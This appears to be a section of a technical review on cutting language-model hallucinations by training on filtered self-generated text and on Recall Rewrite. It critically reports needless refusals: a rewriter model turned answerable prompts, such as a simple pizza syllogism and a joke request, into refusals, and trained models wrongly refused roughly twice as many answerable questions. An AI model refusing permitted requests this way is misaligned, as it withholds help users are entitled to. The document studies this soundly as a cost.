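One filter was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that compared the chat model's claims with the relevant Wikipedia page. MiniCheck was right on 83% of about 3,000 human-labeled claims, almost as often as GPT-4o. The researchers did not run this check on claims from Wikipedia itself because they assumed those were true.

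The other filter was a probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers from inside the chat model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Newman and colleagues gave the model the prompt followed by a single claim, and took the list for the last token from a middle layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

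$$P(\text{supported}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers from the model and *w* is the list of weights. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −1 gives 27%. Training the probe changes only *w*, not the chat model.

The researchers set the probe's weights using claims about a separate group of people, titles and terms, with MiniCheck's verdicts as labels. The probe therefore still depends on Wikipedia, but it needs far fewer pages than checking every training answer would. For biographies, claims about 250 people were enough.

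Newman and colleagues interpret the probe's output as what the model believes. A more cautious interpretation is that the probe detects a pattern in the model's activations that often accompanies supported claims. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested two open models and found that such methods are difficult to extend to model-generated statements. Newman and colleagues reduced this problem by training a separate probe for each model, subject and source of text, so each probe filtered the same kind of claim it was trained on.

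### Keeping the training answers equally long

The probe rejected more claims than MiniCheck did, so the training answers it filtered would have been shorter. To keep length from affecting the comparison, Newman and colleagues cut all four versions of each answer (two sources, two filters) to the number of claims left in the version with the fewest.

Suppose the Wikipedia text about one person has 25 claims, 12 of which pass the probe. Of the model's own claims, 15 pass MiniCheck and nine pass the probe. Every version then keeps nine claims. The versions filtered by the probe keep the nine with the highest probabilities, and the model's own text filtered by MiniCheck keeps the nine with the highest MiniCheck scores. The unfiltered Wikipedia text keeps its first nine.

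This makes the lengths equal but still favours the model's own text, because its training answers contain the claims that a filter rated most certain, whereas the Wikipedia version contains whatever comes first on the page. This selection could explain some of the difference between the two sources.

### Results for each training set

The table shows Mistral's results on biographies of 932 people who were not in the training data. Factuality is the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports, according to MiniCheck. The scores for trained models are averages over three runs, which varied little.

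| Training text | Filter | Factuality | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Mistral's own | Random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Mistral's own | MiniCheck | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Mistral's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on Mistral's own text, filtered by the probe, raised factuality 22 points more than training on Wikipedia text did. The Mistral text was nevertheless less accurate, since MiniCheck found support for only 86% of its claims.

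The other models and subjects gave similar results.

| Subject | Model | Before training | Wikipedia text | Own text, MiniCheck | Own text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6% | 54.9% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Biographies | Llama 2 | 31.6% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Biographies | Gemma | 25.5% | 36.2% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6% | 34.4% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Plots | Llama 2 | 47.4% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
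| Plots | Gemma | 28.7% | 21.4% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Medical terms | Llama 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 57.9% | 65.1% |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 43.6% | 44.1% | 54.6% | 60.7% |

Training on Wikipedia text sometimes made a model less factual. On plots, it lowered Llama 2's factuality from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4%, while training on their own text improved both models.

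The source of the text mattered more than the filter. Averaged over the nine rows, training on the model's own text filtered with MiniCheck scored 20 points higher than training on Wikipedia text, and switching from MiniCheck to the probe added another five points.

Newman and colleagues think Wikipedia text did worse because it contained more facts the models had not learned, as in the earlier experiments with short answers. Consistent with this, filtering the Wikipedia text with the probe raised factuality by 6 to 30 points, even though the researchers treated all the discarded claims as true. Llama 2's probe rejected every Wikipedia claim about people, which left nothing to train on. The probe also tended to help most with people and titles that appear rarely in a large collection of web text. But the researchers did not test which facts the models had already learned, so unfamiliar facts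 are a likely but unproven cause.

### How much came from shorter answers

Newman and colleagues' random filter kept an equal number of the model's own claims, without regard to whether they were true. Training on these claims still raised Mistral's factuality on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the 47-point gain from the probe-filtered text. Training on verified facts about people from Wikipedia raised it to 54.9%, only 1.5 points higher than training on the random selection, which included many false claims.

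The random filter usually produced less than half of the gain from probe-filtered text. Across the nine combinations of model and subject, its share ranged from 19% to 67%, with a median of 26%. Most of the improvement usually came from choosing the right claims, but a developer who compared only the first and last rows of Mistral's table would overestimate the value of the probe filter.

The random filter probably helped by shortening answers, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests of response length, and by increasing refusals. The paper does not explain how refusals affect the factuality score, but the results suggest that they are excluded from it. The best biography model refused 29.3% of prompts, so it could not have scored 76.6% if each refusal counted as zero. With the random filter, Mistral refused 66.5% of plot prompts, so it would have scored higher than 52.1% if each refusal counted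 as fully supported.

As with FActScore, excluding refusals can leave a model with easier prompts, so the comparison with the untrained Mistral is less reliable. This is less of a problem when comparing training sets on biographies, because Mistral refused between 27% and 32% of those prompts whichever set it was trained on.

### Lost detail and vague claims

Training Mistral on its own probe-filtered text cut its biographies from about 63 claims to about 10 and raised refusals from 1% to 29%. Multiplying these figures by factuality, with a refusal counted as no claims, gives a rough estimate of 18 supported and 44 unsupported claims per prompt before training, and six supported and two unsupported after. The trained model made far fewer errors but also provided about 70% less correct information.

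The length control caused some of this loss by shortening every training answer to the length of the most heavily filtered version. A developer would have no reason to do that and could keep every claim that passed the filter.

The remaining claims were also vaguer. Newman and colleagues examined about 100 claims on which the two filters disagreed. Only the probe accepted that George Washington's mother remarried and that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer published books. Only MiniCheck accepted that Washington was born at Popes Creek Landing and that von Raumer became a professor at the University of Halle. Some claims that MiniCheck rejected were true but too vague for the filter to match to the page.

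A model can learn from such examples to write things that are nearly always true of anyone. After training, one of Mistral's biographies read in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two annotators rated the detail in 100 biographies from this model, ignoring accuracy. They gave 0 for a refusal or only trivial content, 1 for a vague or disfluent answer and 2 for a detailed one. The average was 0.95, or 1.15 without the 17 refusals. Both annotators gave a 2 to only 37% of the biographies, whereas the model's biographies before training were always quite detailed.

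Counting claims hides this loss because a claim that someone "was born" counts as much as one that gives the date and place of birth. Newman and colleagues did not have people rate fluency separately or test the models on general requests, as Lin and colleagues did.

Later methods are designed to preserve more content. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) builds training answers from the model's reasoning. Only sentences labelled reliable can supply facts, but unverifiable sentences can still help the answer flow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards coverage as well as accuracy. In its case study, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model gave a much longer answer with fewer visible errors after training, but the case study covered only one question.

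### Transfer between biographies, plots and medical terms

Newman and colleagues also tested Mistral and Llama 2 on subjects that were not in the models' training data. The table shows Mistral's results on biographies after training on its own text about each subject, filtered with a probe.

| Training subject | Factuality on biographies | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
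| Biographies | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |
| Plots | 68.6% | 13.7 | 44.5% |
| Medical terms | 56.8% | 9.3 | 3.1% |

Training on plots produced 83% of the gain from training on biographies, and training on medical terms produced 58%. Neither set was about people's lives, so the model must have learned something more general than facts about the training subjects.

Much of the improvement that carried over between subjects could come from shorter answers. Mistral scored 53.4% on biographies after training on randomly selected claims about other people, only three points below its score after training on medical terms. The model trained on plots did much better, but it refused almost half of the prompts and so probably avoided many of the hardest ones. Newman and colleagues did not test random selection across subjects, which would have shown whether the improvement came from choosing better claims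 or from giving shorter answers.

Mistral also improved on the other two subjects. It scored 59.7% on plots after training on biographies and 54.1% after training on medical terms, compared with 70.9% after training on plots. It scored 53.6% on medical terms after training on biographies and 52.0% after training on plots, compared with 68.8% after training on medical terms. The model trained on biographies refused no medical prompts and wrote about 24 claims per answer, so refusals cannot explain its gain on medical terms.

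Llama 2's results were less consistent. Training on medical terms raised its factuality on biographies from 31.6% to 49.2% but barely changed its score on plots, which went from 47.4% to 46.4%. These comparisons cannot show which subject makes the best training data, because the training sets differed in size and the researchers equalised answer length only within each subject.

### From Wikipedia text to human corrections

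The three chat models in Newman and colleagues' study each had about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. A current model has learned more of Wikipedia's content, so training on verified text might harm it less. The long-answer tests all covered subjects with a Wikipedia article, about which the model had learned at least something. If a model had learned nothing about a field, training it on its own filtered text would mainly teach it to refuse.

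MiniCheck also supplied the labels for the probe and judged the results. If it tends to accept certain kinds of claim, the probe could learn to select them, and the trained model would score well for producing them. On short trivia questions, the probe had no advantage. Mistral's own answers gave 72.9% accuracy when MiniCheck filtered them and 71.0% when the probe did.

Newman and colleagues compared training on model-written text with training on Wikipedia text. A human correction falls between the two, because the annotator starts from the model's own draft but may add outside facts. A correction that only deletes false claims most resembles the model's own text filtered by MiniCheck, which did better than Wikipedia text for every model and subject.

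The more false claims annotators replace, the more of the facts in the corrected text come from outside the model. They would have to replace about 70% of the claims in a biography by the untrained Mistral. If a stronger model's answer had one false claim in 20, 95% of the claims in the corrected answer would still be the model's own.

Developers could also run a probe on the replacement claims alone and delete those it rejects. Filtering Wikipedia text this way helped whenever any claims remained, but the models still did better when trained on their own probe-filtered text. The probe would also reject some true and specific details that annotators had spent time finding.

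## Rewriting human answers to fit what the model can recall

Filtering Wikipedia text with a probe made it better training data, even though the discarded claims were assumed to be true. In August 2026, Becker and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary chat data. They took 3,468 requests and crowd-written answers from OASST1, the Open Assistant collection used for FLAME. They deleted the claims that the base Qwen 3 4B model could not recall, then trained that model on the remaining text. The training data are therefore human-written answers edited by a model, not human corrections.

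### How Recall Rewrite works

The method, called Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for everything except answering the test questions.

1. GPT-5 mini lists the claims someone would have to know to write the answer. These include unstated background, such as the three-line form of a haiku.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each claim, trying not to give the answer away.
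3. The base model answers each question twice from memory.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers states the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It deletes the claims that the base model does not recall consistently, and changes the rest of the text as little as possible. If too little is left, a refusal becomes the training target.

The base model passes the test on a claim if at least two of its answers to the five questions state the claim and no more than two contradict it. Requiring two matching answers guards against a single question that gives the answer away, and tolerating some contradictions allows for vague questions. Claims that rest on opinion, the prompt or general reasoning stay in the response without a test.

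One person asked what dark matter is. The crowd-written answer described it as a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field, and said it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27% instead. That is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the model had learned a related figure but applied it to the wrong total. Recall Rewrite deleted the 85% figure, although it was correct, and kept the rest of the answer unchanged.

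Most answers changed little. The base model recalled 79% of the 39,853 claims tested. GPT-5 mini deleted the other 8,199 and turned 302 answers into refusals. Of the remaining 3,165 answers, 1,127 had no claims deleted, and the median answer kept 97% of its length.

### Errors in the recall test

The test sometimes rejects claims that the model can recall. One human answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and three of the questions produced an answer with the wrong city. GPT-5 mini therefore deleted the claim. For 5% of the deleted claims, at least six of the ten answers had stated the claim correctly. For another 19%, no answer contradicted the claim, but too few stated it in full.

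Recall tests can also mistake a difference in wording for a lack of knowledge. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly but its fine-tuned version got wrong under exact matching. In 77% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Recall Rewrite should reduce this problem because it compares meanings instead of exact words, but its judge still rejected answers about "language models" as evidence for a claim about "large language models".

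GPT-5 mini also wrote some unnecessary refusals. In one prompt, the user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizzas. The crowd-written answer was correctly "no", but GPT-5 mini replaced it with a refusal even though it had deleted no claims. Code appeared in 31% of the answers it replaced with refusals, compared with 14% of the others.

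### Three other ways to choose the training text

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with standard SFT on the unchanged answers and with three other methods. One was UNIT, which Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, based on the model's token probabilities. For each token in a claim, UNIT takes the model's most probable alternatives. A second model separates those that would keep the claim's meaning from those that would contradict it, and ignores the rest. If these two groups have total probabilities *s*ₜ and *d*ₜ, the claim's uncertainty is

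$$U = 1 - \prod_t \frac{s_t}{s_t + d_t}$$

Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in", the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.6 and Kraków 0.3, with the rest going to words that neither support nor contradict the claim. The fraction for that token is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the fraction is 1 for every other token, the claim's uncertainty is about 0.33. UNIT deletes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in the dataset, and a rewriter model combines each answer's remaining claims into a new answer. UNIT would delete a quarter of the claims even if the model could recall them all.

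The second method, FLAME, trains on the model's own unchecked answers to factual requests. The third, Evidence Rewrite, is new and checks those answers. The base model first expands its answer to about twice the length. GPT-4o mini then deletes the claims that Wikipedia does not support and rewrites the rest as a new answer. Both methods keep the human answer when a request needs no factual knowledge.

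The table shows results on biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims are estimates based on the published shares. FActScore here counts refusals as fully supported.

| Training method | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4% |
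| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4% |

FLAME did not improve on standard SFT, although Lin and colleagues had reported a gain of almost five points on biographies. The two methods also tied at 74.4% on WildHalu, a test covering 500 real-world subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, whose own answers were probably more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model's. Evidence Rewrite removes false claims from the model's own answers, and its better score supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues also trained on ten answers to each factual request, whereas the procedure Becker and colleagues describe uses one.

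UNIT may offer the best compromise in the table. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept almost all the supported ones, without making the model refuse more often.

### How much of the gain came from refusals

Recall Rewrite raised FActScore by 42 points over standard SFT, but it also raised refusals from 4 to 252, and each refusal counted as a perfect answer. Removing them gives the average for the 248 biographies that the model did write:

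$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52$$

The same calculation for standard SFT gives about 34, so the gain shrinks from 42 points to about 19.

Even in this comparison, the averages cover different people. Recall Rewrite's average leaves out 248 people for whom the standard model wrote a biography. For 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer in a biography with one true claim and 21 false ones.

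Becker and colleagues also report results for the 248 people about whom both models wrote. The standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims was 49% for the standard model and 56% for Recall Rewrite. The gap for the same people is therefore about eight points before rounding, compared with 20 points in the table. Some of this gap may come from brevity, since the Recall Rewrite biographies contained about 40% fewer claims.

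Many of the refusals were still useful. The published totals imply that, for people whom only the standard model described, its biographies averaged about six true claims and 21 false ones.

The tradeoff was worse on WildHalu, where the model knew more. On the 444 prompts that both models answered, Recall Rewrite removed an average of 3.3 true claims and 1.9 false ones. It also refused 55 prompts, including eight for which at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true. One of the eight was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were correct.

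Recall Rewrite's results also depended heavily on the number of refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues reduced these from 302 to 100 and kept the same recall test, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and FActScore fell from 76.4% to 49.7%. The model made only 2,989 supported claims, and the share of claims that were supported fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1% on biographies. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite still had a small advantage over UNIT, with 82.8% of claims supported compared with 81.2%.

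### Changing only the share of recalled claims

The methods differ in several ways at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained three versions of Qwen on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The first version's answers kept only factual claims that the base model could recall. It could recall half of the claims in the second version's answers and none in the third's.

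| Recalled share of factual claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share | Supported share on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Training only on recalled claims gave the most accurate answers on both tests. Shorter training answers cannot explain this, because that version's training answers were the longest of the three. But the other two versions performed almost identically, so the harm did not grow steadily with the share of unfamiliar claims, unlike in the 2024 experiment with short questions.

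All three versions of the training data contained the same 302 refusals, yet the models trained on them refused to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies respectively. One possible explanation is that a model learns to refuse when it recalls little only if every full answer in its training data contains facts it can recall. Answers that state facts it cannot recall may instead teach it the guessing habit that Schulman described.

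Factors other than familiarity also matter. The model trained with no recalled claims had a slightly higher share of supported claims in its biographies than the standard SFT model (39.1% compared with 36.0%), even though the base model could recall about four fifths of the claims in the standard training answers. The training answers for the model with no recalled claims contained fewer claims and included refusals, and that model wrote shorter biographies. Any of these differences could have helped. The experiment also used only one base model and one dataset.

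### Refusing questions that have answers

A model that refuses more often usually correctly refuses more unanswerable questions but wrongly refuses more answerable ones. Becker and colleagues measured both with UnknownBench, a test from *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023). Half of their questions had no answer because they contained false premises, invented concepts, or made-up words in place of real nouns. The table shows the share of questions refused, with the figures for answerable questions calculated from the published precision and recall.

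| Type of question | Unanswerable, standard SFT | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, standard SFT | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Replaced nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the rate of needless refusals in every group. The share of all questions handled correctly rose by three to four points in two groups but fell by two points in the false-premise group. A developer would have to decide whether catching more unanswerable questions is worth the extra refusals.

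General ability fell slightly, from an average of 69.8% to 68.9% over four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions. The instruction-following score fell three points, entirely because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The training data had included a refusal to answer "Tell me a funny joke!"

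On the mathematics test, the model's answers changed from right to wrong on 102 problems and from wrong to right on 71. It refused none of these problems. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between training runs, but if each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Repeating the training would show whether the loss is real.

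### What later training stages add

Becker and colleagues tested checkpoints from each training stage of the Olmo 3 7B chat model to see what training after SFT adds. Ettinger and colleagues had trained that model on the Dolci collection. Becker and colleagues also trained the Olmo base model on OASST1, with and without Recall Rewrite.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share | Supported share on WildHalu |
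|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci, SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Dolci, then preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Dolci, then reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| OASST1, standard SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| OASST1, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

On biographies, most of the improvement from Dolci training came with preference training, which also added almost all the refusals. Unlike Recall Rewrite, it increased the number of supported claims. The finished Olmo model averaged about 18 supported claims in each biography it wrote, compared with about 10 for the Recall Rewrite model. On WildHalu, the later stages barely changed accuracy, and Recall Rewrite did better than all three official checkpoints. The training sets differ in size and content, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of each method.

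Becker and colleagues did not test whether preference training or reinforcement learning after Recall Rewrite would add to its gains or undo them. They also did not apply Recall Rewrite to a finished chat model, where a developer collecting corrections would usually start. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but it made 6,100 supported claims, compared with 2,561 for the Recall Rewrite model, and 60.5% of its claims were supported. A model like this may gain less from training that mainly teaches caution.

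The tests also covered only requests to describe a single subject. They did not cover long conversations, specialist fields or answers that combine facts about many things. Automatic checkers assessed the answers, and nobody rated their fluency.

### The cost of testing recall

Processing all 3,468 answers cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per answer. Writing the questions accounted for $27.64 and judging the base model's replies for $10.92. These fees exclude running the base model, which wrote about 400,000 replies, two for each question. At this rate, 10,000 answers would cost about $127, whereas human correction would cost at least $25,000 if annotators took as long as StepFun's and earned FaithDial's wages. But the recall test doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it can't replace the annotators.

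Developers would also have to repeat the test for each new base model. Qwen failed to recall 20.6% of the factual claims and Olmo 19.3%, though not necessarily the same ones. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure better suited to diagnosing problems than to preparing large training sets, which would need a test that uses fewer resources.

### When annotators add facts the model cannot recall

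Recall Rewrite conflicts with ordinary correction. An annotator who looks up Marie Curie's birthplace replaces Kraków with Warsaw in the draft. If the model keeps answering Kraków when questioned, Recall Rewrite would delete Warsaw, and the training answer would contain neither the false birthplace nor the correct one.

Recall Rewrite leaves false claims in the training data if the model recalls them consistently. For example, a crowdworker's answer may repeat a popular myth that the model has also learned. An annotator checking the answer against a source could catch the myth.

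Developers could therefore have annotators check every claim and run the recall test only on the replacements, which would cost about a tenth of a cent per claim in fees. For facts the model lacks, Becker and colleagues recommend giving it retrieved documents or doing further pre-training.

No one has compared this combination with ordinary correction. Becker and colleagues started from answers people wrote from scratch, and about a fifth of the factual claims in those answers failed the recall test. In a lightly edited draft, most claims would already come from the model, so the recall test might change much less.

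### When deletion removes too much

The main objection to deleting true claims is that the model may become less informative. Wu and colleagues found this in their own tests of UNIT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers. Using UNIT to remove the uncertain claims from this data raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies from 50% to 71%. But its informativeness score fell from 15.6 to 10.0 when GPT-4o compared its answers with a reference model's, ignoring whether they were true. Llama became less informative with every data mixture they tried. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gained less accuracy, and its informativeness rose in some tests and fell in others.

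Some of the deleted facts may also be ones the model could recall if it reasoned first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the tested facts directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Recall Rewrite asked the base model for one-sentence answers without reasoning. A developer who used the same test when building a reasoning model could delete many facts that the finished model would be able to recall.

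An alternative is to keep the uncertain claims and train the model to flag them. Wu and colleagues tested this by leaving the human answers unchanged and adding a list of the claims that UNIT classified as uncertain. The trained models wrote similar lists after their own answers. Accuracy and informativeness did not change significantly, so the method avoided the losses from deletion.

The lists were not much use for finding errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the models listed and the share of true claims they left out. The results ranged from 49% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with the best possible cut-off for each test, UNIT's uncertainty scores would have reached only 57% to 66%. Someone checking only the flagged claims would therefore miss many false ones.
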